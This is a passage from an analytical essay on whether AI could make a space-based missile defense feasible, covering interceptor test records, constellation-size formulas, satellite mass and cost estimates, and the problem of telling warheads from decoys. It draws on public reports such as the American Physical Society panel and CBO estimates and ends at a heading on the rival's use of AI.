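*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists the first 19 tests, up to March 2019, with the reason for each failure. Eight were clear misses. In three of them, the kill vehicle, the part that rams the warhead, failed to separate from its booster. In two others, the interceptor never left the ground. One kill vehicle had a faulty sensor cooling system, and two had guidance problems. In a ninth test, in 2006, the kill vehicle struck the target a glancing blow, which the Missile Defense Agency counts as a hit but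 the Pentagon's testing office does not. Better software for identifying warheads would not have prevented the five failures that occurred before the kill vehicle could start searching for one.

Repairs were also slow. A newer version of the kill vehicle missed in January 2010 because of a guidance failure, missed again that December, and didn't hit a target until June 2014. The American Physical Society panel counts seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle in 15 years. The Missile Defense Agency canceled the most recent, a complete redesign, in 2019 after its cost had tripled. Published costs for seven of the tests between 2008 and 2019 add up to more than $1.7 billion.

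AI might have shortened some of this. It can read telemetry quickly, compare a failed flight with thousands of simulated ones and propose a repair within days. But the agency would still have had to build the repaired interceptor, prepare a target, clear a stretch of ocean and fly the test.

A builder that wants 95 percent confidence that its interceptor hits at least nine times in ten needs 29 hits in a row, or 46 tests if one of them is a miss. At the ground-based interceptor's prices and pace, 29 tests would cost $6 billion to $9 billion, which a superpower could afford, but they would take about 35 years, which is too long even for a superpower.

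The builder of an orbital defense could test faster than that. With thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit, it could spare dozens for tests, and cheaper missiles would make cheaper targets. In 2025 the Missile Defense Agency began planning a much faster series of tests. The agency and the Pentagon's testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), have both said that testing more often would take more trained staff and more test ranges. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, DOT&E's review of fiscal year 2025, shows how slowly ranges grow. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because the plan lacked resources for future flights. The agency has since funded one new test ship and part of a second, and it expects them to be fully operational in fiscal years 2030 and 2031.

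The past tests were also easier than an attack would be. The American Physical Society panel notes that in every successful test, the agency chose the hour so that the kill vehicle would see a sunlit target against a dark background. When there were decoys, the agency made them much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead and gave the interceptor data on the difference in advance. When a reporter asked about the panel's criticisms, an agency spokesperson pointed to recent successes under "operationally realistic scenarios," according to the American Institute of Physics. Some later tests were harder. In March 2019 the agency launched two interceptors at a single long-range missile, and the second hit another object in the threat cloud, as planned. In December 2023 the agency tested a way to engage missiles sooner, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to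 Engage More Rapidly*. The panel, writing after both tests, notes that the system has never faced a salvo.

An orbital shield would have to cope with many missiles launched almost at once. To rehearse, the builder would need to launch dozens of its own long-range missiles within minutes from an area about the size of the rival's missile fields. Those missiles would carry decoys based on the builder's guesses about the rival's. Safety rules already prevent the United States from testing its ground-based system from end to end along the paths that enemy missiles would take. A long run of hits on single missiles would show that the interceptors work, but not whether the network can assign hundreds of them at once while the rival jams its links.

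### Simulation and certification

A builder with excellent AI would try to make up for missing flight tests with simulation. Simulations are software, so AI should help a great deal in building them. DOT&E considers a complete digital simulation of the US missile defense system necessary for judging whether the system works. The Missile Defense Agency was building one but cut its funding in fiscal year 2024 and didn't restore it the next year. A team with AI agents could plausibly write such a simulation much faster than the agency planned to.

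The simulation would still need data from flights. DOT&E wants realistic intercept tests partly so that engineers can check their models against the results, for instance on what debris looks like after a hit. It also finds the agency's models of enemy countermeasures, jamming and large salvos inadequate. The American Physical Society panel adds that the agency tends to use optimistic models of its own system and simple ones of the battlefield. If the builder's model of a decoy is wrong, running more simulated battles on faster computers will repeat the error.

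Certification likewise involves both paperwork and testing. AI can draft the thousands of pages of documents that a certifying office reads, and check them for gaps. The office also wants evidence that the weapon works, and for an interceptor the most convincing evidence comes from flight tests. A government could certify a weapon on simulation alone. The United States came close in 2004, when it began fielding ground-based interceptors before their design had hit a target in a test. Twenty years later, the panel still expected those interceptors to be unreliable.

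The pressure to succeed also slows testing. The panel points out that tests are the most visible sign of what a missile defense can do, which discourages the agency from running more tests or harder ones. Better AI wouldn't remove that pressure, and a builder that hopes to coerce its rival would have even more reason to avoid a public miss.

### What the rival has to test

The rival has less to build, since it can add countermeasures to missiles it already owns and has no constellation to maintain. It can also test more easily, because offensive missiles fly often. The US Navy tested its Trident II missile dozens of times before deploying it in 1990 and has flown about five a year since, roughly six times the rate of the ground-based intercept tests. An intercept test needs a target, an interceptor and several sensors to work on the same day. Lewis and Grego describe a May 2007 test in which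 the target failed and the interceptor was not launched.

The same list shows that countermeasures can fail too. In December 2008 the United States tried to test its own interceptor against balloon decoys, but the decoys didn't deploy. A rival that has never flown its decoys can't be sure that they will open or look right to an infrared sensor. If it does fly them, the builder's satellites and radars may record how they look and move, and the builder can train its software on the recordings. Each recorded test improves the builder's simulation, which is an advantage for a builder with better AI.

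The rival can avoid some of that exposure. The American Physical Society panel thinks that decoys made to look like warheads might need flight tests, but that a state could adequately test balloons that enclose the warhead by using ground facilities, where nobody would see them. AI could help the rival choose designs that need few flights. The rival could also fly misleading decoys in its tests and keep the best ones for war, but it would then know less about whether the best ones work.

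The two sides also need different amounts of proof. A builder that plans to rely on its shield after a first strike must believe that almost none of the rival's surviving missiles will get through. The rival can deter the attack as long as the builder's leaders seriously doubt this. An untested decoy may create enough doubt, and the builder can't remove that doubt without testing its interceptors. But the doubt protects the rival only if the builder's leaders recognize how little they know. A detailed simulation with a 99 percent success rate could persuade them to attack when the real rate is far lower.

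The United States already has trouble keeping up with new missile threats, even before AI makes much difference to hardware. DOT&E has reported since fiscal year 2021 that adversaries develop new threats faster than the Missile Defense Agency can build targets and detailed models to represent them. The office wants the agency to use adjustable models so that engineers can quickly simulate many versions of a threat. AI is well suited to producing those versions. If AI also helps adversaries design real threats faster, the agency will have more threats to test against, but the number of flight tests will grow much more slowly.

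## What AI can and cannot change about the size and cost of a constellation

Cheaper engineering and production would lower the price of each interceptor, but not the number the builder needs. That number depends mainly on how far an interceptor can fly before the missile's engines stop. AI can add some seconds to the flight by shortening the release time, but the rival can take away more by building missiles that burn out sooner.

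### Why most interceptors are out of reach

Satellites in low orbit keep moving past a launch site, so nearly all of the fleet is out of reach when a missile launches. The number of satellites needed to keep one within reach is the area the fleet must cover divided by the area one interceptor can cover. An interceptor can cover a circle whose radius is the distance it can fly in the time available. The fleet must cover a band around the Earth, because a satellite that passes over a launch site in the north also travels equally far south. For a salvo, the number of satellites needed is multiplied by the number of missiles.

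Stein and colleagues use a model of this kind, which Canavan and Teller published in 1990. This formula reproduces the constellation sizes in their tables:

N = n × 4R² sin L / (v(t_burn − t_release) + r)²

N is the number of interceptors, n the number of missiles, R the Earth's radius, L the latitude of the northernmost launch site, v the interceptor's speed and r the radius of the silo field. The interceptor's available flight time is the burn time minus the release time.

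The densest of China's three new silo fields, at Hami, has 110 silos in a circle about 25 kilometers in radius. The US Defense Department expects it to hold solid-fuel missiles of the DF-31 class. Stein and colleagues have not seen a full burn of one, so they estimate that it lasts 190 seconds. An interceptor that leaves 45 seconds after the missile launches has 145 seconds to reach it before the burn ends, and at 4 kilometers per second it can cover 580 kilometers. The defense then needs 33,007 interceptors in orbit, of which one in 300 is within reach of the missiles at any moment. Starlink, the largest constellation in orbit, has about 10,500 satellites.

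The true number is probably higher. The formula allows one interceptor per missile, so a second shot at each would double the fleet. It also assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, and that the circles they can reach cover the globe without overlapping. The American Physical Society panel did not make those last two assumptions, and it estimated that stopping a salvo of ten North Korean Hwasong-18s, which burn for about 170 seconds, would require 16,000 interceptors. That is 1,600 per missile, compared with about 500 from the formula with similar inputs.

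*Space Based Interceptor Scaling*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that a wider launch area helps the builder. By the formula, if China spread the same 110 missiles over a circle with a 300-kilometer radius, the builder would need about 15,600 interceptors instead of 33,000, though the missiles would be harder to destroy in a first strike.

### How many seconds AI can save

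Detection takes about 30 of the 45 seconds in the Hami example, because early-warning satellites can't reliably see a solid-fuel missile until it has climbed to about 7 kilometers, above most of the cloud. The defense then tracks the missile for about 15 seconds to work out where an interceptor could meet it, so the 45 seconds include no time to decide whether to fire.

If a crew took 30 seconds to make that decision, the release time would be 75 seconds and the constellation would grow to about 51,000 interceptors. Leaving the decision to AI would save about 18,000 of them. If AI also made the tracking instantaneous, the release time would drop to 30 seconds and the constellation to 27,319, saving about 5,700 more. The American Physical Society panel says that machine learning and better sensors might shorten both tracking and deciding, but that nobody has yet quantified by how much.

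Getting the release time below 30 seconds requires detecting the missile sooner, and better software can't make a sensor see through clouds. Stein and colleagues include a 15-second case, which would need a breakthrough in sensing as well as a highly automated command system. It would reduce the constellation to 22,985, or 30 percent below the 45-second figure. AI might help engineers design the sensors, but the builder would still have to launch them and show that they work in bad weather.

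The CBO's figure of 7,800 satellites for ten missiles may already include this gain. The CBO doesn't state its release time, but Stein and colleagues infer from their own modeling that it was close to 15 seconds. If so, AI that achieved that release time would make the CBO's estimate more realistic but wouldn't reduce the number of satellites.

A 15-second release time also increases the risk of shooting at the wrong rocket. Stein and colleagues warn that the system might attack a peaceful space launch or a sounding rocket, a small research rocket that never reaches orbit. AI may get better at telling rockets apart, but some are nearly identical. Russia built its Dnepr satellite launcher from the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and launched it from the same silos. Fifteen seconds after ignition, the system could not tell from the exhaust plume which one was flying.

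A false alarm in peacetime could lead an interceptor to destroy another country's satellite launcher. It would also use up the interceptor, and a rival could deliberately trigger false alarms to cause this waste. Stein and colleagues imagine China depleting the constellation by regularly launching sounding rockets whose plumes resemble a DF-31's. A builder planning a first strike could reduce these risks by keeping people in charge until the attack began, then switching to automatic fire. The constellation would still be vulnerable to cheap boosters launched alongside the real missiles.

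Wright reports that Booz Allen's presenters appeared to argue that AI tracking would let the defense fire interceptors very early, but he doubts that firing so early would help. Between 30 and 45 seconds after launch, the missile travels less than 10 kilometers, so the defense can tell little about where it is going. An interceptor fired on such a poor estimate needs extra fuel to correct its course, which makes it heavier. By 75 seconds, the missile has traveled about 70 kilometers and dropped its first stage, so the defense knows much better where to aim.

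Priedhorsky and Wells (2026), two physicists who served on the American Physical Society panel, reach a more favorable result in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*. In their simulations, interceptors can usefully launch as soon as the defense identifies a threat, before it knows the threat's precise trajectory, and correct their course as new data arrive. Each interceptor can then reach farther, so fewer are needed. This requires motors that can vary their thrust over a wide range, which an ordinary solid-fuel booster can't do. Priedhorsky and Wells show the benefit of a short release time but leave the problem of reliable early detection, on which it depends, to later work.

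### What the rival gains from a faster burn

Stein and colleagues give the figures in the first row of this table. The other rows apply the same formula to faster-burning missiles in the same 110 silos.

| Burn time | Interceptors, 45-second release | Interceptors, 30-second release | Interceptors, 15-second release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 33,007 | 27,319 | 22,985 |
| 100 seconds | about 201,000 | about 130,000 | about 91,000 |
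| 60 seconds | about 1.7 million | about 575,000 | about 287,000 |

If the builder achieves the 15-second release time and the rival responds with missiles that burn for 100 seconds, the constellation has to grow about fourfold, from 22,985 to about 91,000. That is nearly three times what the builder needed before it improved its release time.

Physicists were studying fast-burning missiles decades ago. Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a solid-fuel missile could burn out in 100 seconds if it were only 5 percent heavier. Stein and colleagues also cite an account in which a report to one of the early Strategic Defense Initiative panels estimated that a 60-second burn would reduce a missile's payload by less than 20 percent. Russia reportedly designed its Topol-M to burn out much faster than the Topol, which takes 186 seconds. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense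 now* (2026), two MIT physicists expect Russia, China and North Korea to shorten their missiles' burn times if the United States deploys a boost-phase system. AI could help design these missiles, but rivals don't need it to build them.

Shortening the release time reduces the size of a constellation more when the missiles burn faster. Stein and colleagues calculate the constellation needed against four mobile North Korean missiles with a hypothetical 100-second burn. Cutting the release time from 45 to 15 seconds reduces it from 9,141 interceptors to 3,830, or by 58 percent, compared with 30 percent for slower-burning missiles. AI therefore offsets some of the growth in the constellation that a faster burn requires, but in this example even the smaller constellation has almost 1,000 interceptors for each missile.

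Large liquid-fuel missiles are the best targets for an orbital defense. Stein and colleagues model a field with 34 silos for Russia's new Sarmat, and they assume the missile burns for 245 seconds, like the SS-18 it replaces. If interceptors launch after 30 seconds and have until 100 seconds after burnout to reach the missiles, 2,646 are enough. However, most of the warheads may have separated by then. If the interceptors have to arrive before burnout, the formula gives about 5,500. Russia could also remove the targets available after burnout by giving each warhead its own small propulsion unit, which it tested on a Topol-M in 2017.

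The builder of a constellation can respond faster than its rival. It can update its tracking software across the whole fleet in a day, if the satellites have suitable sensors and motors. The rival can't make its existing missiles burn faster, so it has to design new ones, test them in flight and put them into silos. For some years, the builder could benefit from better software without facing faster-burning missiles.

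### Why the satellites are heavy

The builder can also enlarge each interceptor's circle by making the interceptor faster, but it pays for speed in mass. The rocket equation gives the relation:

initial mass / final mass = e^(Δv / v_e)

Here Δv is the change in speed and v_e is the speed of the exhaust. For a solid-fuel booster, Wright uses an effective exhaust speed of 2.75 kilometers per second. Each additional 2.75 kilometers per second of Δv multiplies the starting mass by about 2.7, before adding any casing to hold the fuel. AI may find slightly better propellants or lighter casings, but it can't stop the starting mass from growing exponentially with Δv.

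Wright applies the equation first to the kill vehicle, which has a mass of about 30 kilograms without fuel. Nearly half of that is in the thrusters and their plumbing, because the vehicle has to accelerate sideways at 15 g in its last ten seconds. To hit a maneuvering missile, it needs enough fuel to change its speed by a total of 2.5 kilometers per second, and the fuel and tanks bring it to 95 kilograms. A booster has to push those 95 kilograms out of orbit toward the missile. Each interceptor also sits in a "lifejacket" that powers and protects it in orbit, which Wright assumes adds 40 percent to the mass.

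The total mass depends on how far apart the satellites are. Wright considers 2,000 satellites in 20 orbits, facing missiles that burn for three minutes. If the satellites are evenly spaced, each interceptor has to reach about 510 kilometers. An interceptor that leaves 45 seconds after the missile launches must travel at 4.4 kilometers per second, and its satellite weighs 855 kilograms. If it leaves at 75 seconds, to give people time to decide, the speed rises to 6.6 kilometers per second and the satellite's mass to 2,490 kilograms. AI that could safely replace the human decision would therefore cut the satellite's mass by about two-thirds.

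The even spacing leaves many places with only one interceptor in reach. If the builder instead puts the satellites in groups of five to engage several missiles at once, each interceptor has to reach about 955 kilometers. An interceptor that leaves at 45 seconds needs a speed of 9.9 kilometers per second, and its satellite weighs 19,900 kilograms. One that leaves at 75 seconds can't arrive in time, because even if it accelerated at 15 g for the whole 100 seconds available, it would cover only about 735 kilometers.

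Wright made these calculations to test the much lighter design promoted in Booz Allen's *Brilliant Swarms Is a Space-Based Missile Defense System*. The company proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites of 40 to 80 kilograms each, for $25 billion. Wright estimates that the fueled kill vehicle alone would weigh more than an entire satellite in that proposal.

He also tried a satellite of 240 kilograms, three times the company's upper figure. With no decision time, 2,000 of these satellites, evenly spaced, would cover 23 percent of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. The rival could track the satellites and launch through the gaps. Closing the gaps would take about 14,000 satellites, and over most of the area that fleet could engage only one missile at a time from any one place.

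Better design tools might produce lighter components, which would still help a great deal. In Wright's 855-kilogram satellite, each kilogram of unfueled kill vehicle accounts for about 28 kilograms in orbit. Halving the kill vehicle's unfueled mass from 30 kilograms to 15 would halve the satellite's mass. The American Physical Society panel assumed that modern technology could make interceptors 30 percent lighter than its 2003 study had projected, and it cited a suggestion by Garwin and Theodore Postol that they could be 50 percent lighter.

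But some parts are hard to shrink. A sensor that has to find a target after burnout needs optics wide enough to collect the target's faint infrared light. Leaving that sensor out would save about 3 kilograms but limit the interceptor to the boost phase. Smaller thrusters would save more, but the kill vehicle might then fail to follow a swerving missile. Wright's figures are based on existing hardware, so they don't rule out a lighter thruster by the mid-2030s.

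### What each satellite costs

Stein and colleagues use Wright's method to estimate that a satellite with a 4-kilometer-per-second interceptor weighs 715 kilograms. They price launches at the $74 million that SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9, which can carry 17,500 kilograms to low orbit. That is about $4,200 per kilogram, or $3.0 million per satellite. They add $1.3 million for the interceptor, which brings the total to $4.3 million.

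The $1.3 million figure is deliberately low, which favors the builder. It is a 1991 estimate for Brilliant Pebbles, adjusted for inflation. Booz Allen's price for its constellation comes to nearly $12 million per interceptor, including development. The kill vehicle on an existing ground-based interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money, though the Pentagon bought only a few dozen.

How much AI could save depends on which of these prices is right. The following sums use the study's inputs. If AI cuts the price of a $1.3 million interceptor by 90 percent, the satellite's total cost falls from $4.3 million to $3.1 million, a saving of 27 percent. If the interceptor costs $12 million, the same cut lowers the total from $15 million to $4.2 million, a saving of 72 percent. As Amdahl's law implies, launch costs limit the savings from cheaper interceptors.

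Faster interceptors reduce the number of satellites needed but raise the launch cost. For the Hami field with a 15-second release, Stein and colleagues calculate that a constellation with interceptors that reach 4 kilometers per second would need 22,985 satellites and cost $99 billion to build and launch. At 6 kilometers per second, it would need 10,455 satellites of 1,835 kilograms each and cost $94 billion. At 8 kilometers per second, it would need only 5,950 satellites, but they would weigh 5,420 kilograms each and the total would be $143 billion. These totals assume that a fast interceptor costs no more than a slow one, which is unlikely.

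CBO's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives a much larger estimate, about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, for a system that would carry out the January 2025 executive order. Its cost breakdown also differs. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* puts the interceptor layer at $743 billion of the total, with satellites averaging $22 million each. Launch accounts for less than 5 percent of the layer's cost because the CBO assumes a future price of $500 per kilogram. Without the orbital interceptors, the system would cost $448 billion, according to the passage of the CBO report that Defense One (2026) quotes.

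At the CBO's prices, if AI made everything except launch ten times cheaper, the price of a satellite would fall from $22 million to about $3.2 million. But the constellation could still engage only ten missiles at a time, with two shots at each. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) notes that the CBO's satellites fly in near-polar orbits. These orbits can cover launch sites at any latitude, but they spread the fleet over the entire globe.

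The two estimates differ partly because launch prices are changing fast. Older studies assumed around $10,000 per pound, and launch then made up roughly 40 percent of the cost of a constellation, according to figures in C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). A Falcon 9 launch may cost SpaceX itself as little as $15 million, or $857 per kilogram, though the US military has paid about 50 percent more than commercial customers. The American Physical Society panel quotes Elon Musk's even lower figure of $20 per kilogram to operate SpaceX's much larger Starship. Most of the drop in launch costs came from reusable rockets, and AI contributed little. But cheaper launch makes AI more valuable to the builder, because more of the remaining cost is hardware, which AI can make cheaper.

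The panel also notes that Starlink planned to build and launch its satellites for about $3 million per metric ton. At that rate, a 715-kilogram interceptor satellite would cost $2.1 million in orbit. But no US military program has achieved such savings for a whole system, and cheap commercial satellites may fail too often for a missile defense. AI might help find defects before launch. If it didn't, the builder would have to buy spares, which would use up some of the saving.

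Launch capacity could be a problem even at a low price. The 22,985 satellites for the Hami field would weigh about 16,400 metric tons and need around 960 Falcon 9 launches. Starship would need about 165 launches if it carries 100 tons, as Musk has promised.

Air resistance limits a satellite's life to about five years, so keeping the CBO's constellation at 7,800 satellites would take nearly 1,600 new ones a year, and roughly 30,000 over two decades. Replacing satellites this often makes a constellation expensive to own, but it also gives the builder regular chances to install better hardware. A builder whose AI keeps improving would replace the whole fleet every five years, at whatever price AI had made possible by then. Refueling in orbit could extend the satellites' lives, but Stein and colleagues doubt it would be worth the cost for thousands of interchangeable satellites.

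### The cost of countering one more missile

With a 15-second release time, the Hami constellation has 209 satellites for each missile, so if China adds one more silo and missile to the same field, the builder needs another 209. At $4.3 million each, they cost $0.9 billion. This figure follows from Stein and colleagues' inputs, though they don't give it themselves.

The American Physical Society panel estimates that an intercontinental missile costs about $20 million in 2021 dollars, based on the cost of the American Minuteman III. The builder would therefore spend about 45 times as much as the rival, or somewhat less after adjusting the missile's price for inflation. If each missile also needed a new silo costing another $20 million or so, the ratio would fall to a little over 20. Replacing the satellites every five years would then raise it to about 90 over two decades.

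The panel's own comparison, which used older prices for hardware and launch, was worse for the defense. The panel concluded that the defense would have to spend about 1,000 times the missile's cost to counter each $20 million missile in a salvo. It added that cheaper launches might cut the cost of orbital interceptors by a factor of ten or more.

The next table shows how the $0.9 billion changes as prices fall. It uses the same 715-kilogram satellite and 15-second release time throughout and leaves out replacements.

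| Interceptor price | Launch price per kilogram | Cost of countering one more missile, 190-second burn | Cost of countering one more missile, 100-second burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | $4,200 | $3.1 billion | $12.4 billion |
| $1.3 million | $4,200 | $900 million | $3.5 billion |
| $130,000 | $4,200 | $650 million | $2.6 billion |
| $1.3 million | $500 | $350 million | $1.4 billion |
| $130,000 | $500 | $100 million | $400 million |
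| $130,000 | $20 | $30 million | $120 million |

A tenfold cut in the interceptor's price doesn't bring the builder's cost per extra missile close to the missile's $20 million price unless launch also becomes far cheaper. With both changes, the ratio of the two costs can fall to 5 or even 1.5. Under Pimpale's guesses at an AI-assisted builder's prices, countering each extra missile would cost $31 million to $63 million. If the rival also had to pay for a new silo, the builder would spend less than the rival in the cheapest of these cases.

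That is the best argument for the builder, but it holds only if the interceptor costs a tenth of a price that Stein and colleagues already consider unlikely. Every interceptor also has to work, the sensors have to allow a 15-second release, and the satellites have to survive attack. The rival's missiles have to stay at $20 million each. If AI cut them to a third of that price, the ratio in the last row would rise from 1.5 to 4.5.

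A rival with no AI advantage could still change the result by replacing its missiles. At $20 million each, 110 fast-burning missiles for the existing silos would cost $2.2 billion, plus development costs. Cutting the burn time from 190 seconds to 100 would mean the builder needed about 68,000 more satellites, which would cost around $290 billion at $4.3 million each. Even at the lowest prices in the table, they would cost nearly $10 billion. But the rival would need years to develop and install the new missiles, and until then the smaller constellation would be enough.

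## Decoys and the task of telling them from warheads

Faster-burning missiles make a boost-phase defense so expensive that its builder might try to intercept the warheads in midcourse instead, when there is more time. By then, however, each missile has released its decoys. Every decoy that the defense can't rule out adds to the number of interceptors it needs.

### Why a balloon keeps pace with a warhead

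The Earth pulls harder on a heavy object than on a light one, but a heavy object also takes more force to accelerate. The two effects cancel, so the acceleration due to gravity doesn't depend on mass:

a = GM / r²

Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and r the object's distance from the Earth's center. If a missile releases a balloon and a warhead at the same point and velocity, they follow the same path through space.

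Air resistance adds an acceleration that does depend on mass:

a = ρv²CA / 2m

In this formula, ρ is the density of the air, v is the object's speed, C is a number that depends on its shape, A is its cross-sectional area, and m is its mass. A 1-kilogram balloon with the size and shape of a 300-kilogram warhead would slow down 300 times as fast as the warhead. Above about 100 kilometers there is almost no air, so the two stay together until they reenter the atmosphere.

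A light decoy can therefore use up very expensive interceptors. The American Physical Society panel reports that the United States would fire four or five ground-based interceptors, costing about $70 million each, at every object it couldn't rule out as a warhead. One convincing decoy would thus use up $280 million to $350 million in interceptors. Nine to eleven such objects would use up all 44, so a single missile with one warhead and ten good decoys might exhaust the stock.

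The Next Generation Interceptor will carry several kill vehicles on each rocket, which spreads the cost over more targets. But the panel puts the price of each interceptor at more than half a billion dollars. Even if each carried five kill vehicles, the defense would pay over $100 million for each object it attacked.

### What the sensors measure

Radar measures an object's distance, its speed, and the strength of its echo. A radar with enough bandwidth can also split the echo into slices along the line of sight. The result, called a high-resolution range profile, roughly shows the object's length and its most reflective points. The profile changes as the object spins or wobbles.

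Finer slices require a wider band of frequencies. Wright notes that radars in the X-band, at about 8 to 12 gigahertz, can resolve distances about three times more finely than those in the lower S-band, and that specialists usually consider X-band necessary for discrimination. To save money, the United States built its Long-Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska to work in S-band. A warhead is only about a meter long, and if an X-band radar divided it into six slices, an S-band radar would divide it into two.

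Infrared sensors measure the heat an object gives off. By comparing the object's brightness at different wavelengths, the defense can estimate its temperature and then how much surface is radiating. At long range the object is only a spot of light. According to the American Physical Society panel, a ground-based interceptor's kill vehicle first detects objects about a minute before impact and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Until then it must rely mainly on each spot's brightness and how it changes.

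A rival can deceive these sensors with decoys that resemble warheads, such as balloons with a similar radar echo and temperature. Or it can disguise the warhead as a decoy, which engineers call anti-simulation. If it hides the warhead in one of many similar balloons, the decoys don't have to look like a warhead. A large balloon also makes it harder for the kill vehicle to hit the warhead inside squarely enough to disable it. The rival could also give every object a different shape, coating and motion, so that the warhead doesn't stand out.

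### How many mistakes the defense can afford

Discrimination software gives each object a score, and the defense attacks every object that scores above some threshold. With a lower threshold, it overlooks fewer warheads but wastes more interceptors on decoys. The table gives hypothetical figures for an attack with ten warheads and 200 decoys.

| Warheads recognized | Decoys mistaken for warheads | Objects to intercept | Chance that no warhead is overlooked |
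|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (attack everything) | 100% | 210 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 110 | 99% |
| 99% | 20% | 50 | 90% |
| 95% | 5% | 20 | 60% |

Better AI could improve the figures in both of the first two columns. If it recognized 99.9 percent of the warheads and mistook only 5 percent of the decoys for warheads, the builder would have to attack about 20 objects instead of 210 and would almost never overlook a warhead. That would be worth as much as a tenfold cut in the price of interceptors.

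The last column assumes independent mistakes, but if the warheads are all the same model, software that misjudges one could misjudge all ten.

### What independent reviewers found

The American Physical Society panel cites several earlier reviews that warned about discrimination. In 2010 Congress ordered a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. JASON recommended that the Missile Defense Agency bring in outside laboratories to challenge its systems, including red teams to play the enemy. The agency took seven years to release an unclassified summary. In 2011 the Defense Science Board warned that successful missile defense depended on telling warheads from rocket bodies, loose hardware and deliberate countermeasures.

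The 2012 National Academies review criticized the existing system and proposed adding several X-band radars and new interceptors with their own infrared and visible-light sensors. The radars and interceptors would track the threat cloud for a long time and share their data. The defense would fire once, check the result and fire again if necessary. The reviewers evidently thought that a better design could make some progress against North Korean or Iranian missiles. The Pentagon made smaller upgrades instead.

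In its 2025 report, the American Physical Society panel concluded that new interceptors might fix some of the ground-based system's reliability problems but would not solve the problem of telling warheads from decoys. As of 2021, no flight test of the system had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. The panel doesn't know whether any test has used a tumbling warhead, whose brightness would keep changing. More money hasn't solved this problem so far. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026), written by the panel's chair, puts US spending on ballistic missile defense at over $500 billion in 70 years.

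The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the panel's report, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The panel quotes the Pentagon testing office's finding that the system can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, and accepts that the system may have some of this capability.

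Much of the disagreement is therefore about how good North Korea's decoys are, and the public evidence is indirect. In 1999, US intelligence agencies judged that countries like North Korea would probably have simple countermeasures by the time they flight-tested long-range missiles. Wright goes further and argues that any country able to build such a missile and its warhead could also build effective countermeasures. There is less to dispute about Russia and China, since both have worked on countermeasures for decades.

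### How AI could help the builder discriminate

AI could combine weak evidence from many sensors. Suppose a warhead travels with 20 decoys, so the odds that any one object is the warhead are 1 to 20. If a radar reading is five times as likely to come from a warhead as from a decoy, the odds rise to 5 to 20, or a probability of 20 percent. Two more independent readings of the same strength raise the odds to 125 to 20, or a probability of 86 percent. To prevent this, the rival has to fool several kinds of sensors viewing from several directions at once.

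If the warhead and the decoys are in well-matched balloons, though, each reading is about equally likely from either, so three readings leave the odds about the same. A balloon with a warhead inside might still be slightly warmer or move differently, and AI could be good at noticing this. Whether the difference is detectable depends on how carefully the rival matched the balloons and how sensitive the builder's sensors are.

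Combining data also requires hardware that can share it. The American Physical Society panel notes that current kill vehicles can receive and analyze little information from other sensors after they separate from the booster, though the new interceptor will probably do better. The sea-based X-band radar's field of view is too narrow to cover several missiles at once. Better software also can't recover radar echoes blocked by the ionized gas from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which could hide objects across hundreds of kilometers.

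AI could also assign interceptors to targets. In *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026), Henry Obering, who directed the Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2009, describes orbital interceptors that share tracking data and divide the targets among themselves. He compares this to Ukrainian software that lets artillery engage Russian armor within 35 to 40 seconds.

Coordination of this kind can save many interceptors. If 20 interceptors each picked one of 20 objects at random, about 36 percent of the objects would have no interceptor, while others would have two or more. With coordination, every object gets one. An assignment problem this simple doesn't need AI, which would be more useful when jamming cuts some links and each interceptor has to guess what the others will do. In either case, the defense still has to know which objects are warheads.

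### What published classifiers have achieved

Researchers have published many learned classifiers, programs that learn to sort objects from labeled examples. Much of the open work on missile targets comes from China, and most of it uses simulated data. Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*, try to identify a warhead from its track in a simulation with one warhead and six decoys.

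The simulation is easier than an intercontinental attack in at least two ways. Its warhead moves at about 1 kilometer per second relative to the ground, while an intercontinental one travels at more than 7. Its decoys move at 80 to 123 meters per second relative to the warhead, so within ten seconds each would be at least 800 meters farther from it. If a rival released its decoys more gently, the software would have much smaller differences to work with.

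Other studies use the radar profile or the infrared signal:

- Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Ballistic target HRRP recognition method based on improved whale algorithm and BiGRU*, trained a neural network that reads a sequence of radar data both forward and backward. It identified midcourse targets more accurately than four other algorithms and held up well when the data were noisy.
- *Radar target recognition based on electromagnetic scattering* (2026) reports 93 percent accuracy under heavy noise. The radar echoes came from a simulation, and the work concerns radar targets in general rather than warheads and decoys.
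- *Res-LK-SLR* (2024) sorts infrared signals from distant objects. Its data set contains 135 simulated objects in 14 classes, with 100 for training and 35 for testing, and it includes cloud cover and sensor noise.

An accuracy of 93 percent would not be enough for a missile shield. If software had an independent 93 percent chance of recognizing each of ten warheads, it would find all ten less than half the time. Small tests also can't establish the accuracy a shield would need. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on 35 test objects, its true error rate could be as high as 8 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

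*Res-LK-SLR* also notes that real infrared recordings of such objects are scarce and expensive. Most researchers therefore train on idealized simulations, and their methods do noticeably worse in practice. *Physics-Based Synthetic Training for Automatic Target Detection in Radar Imaging* is more encouraging, though it doesn't deal with missiles. It trained radar detectors only on simulated echoes and then tested them on measurements from three real radars. Some of what the detectors had learned carried over, but they sometimes reported a target where there was no separate physical object.

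Governments probably have better data than these researchers, including recordings of their own tests and of other countries' launches. Classified software may therefore do better than anything published.

### How AI could help the rival deceive

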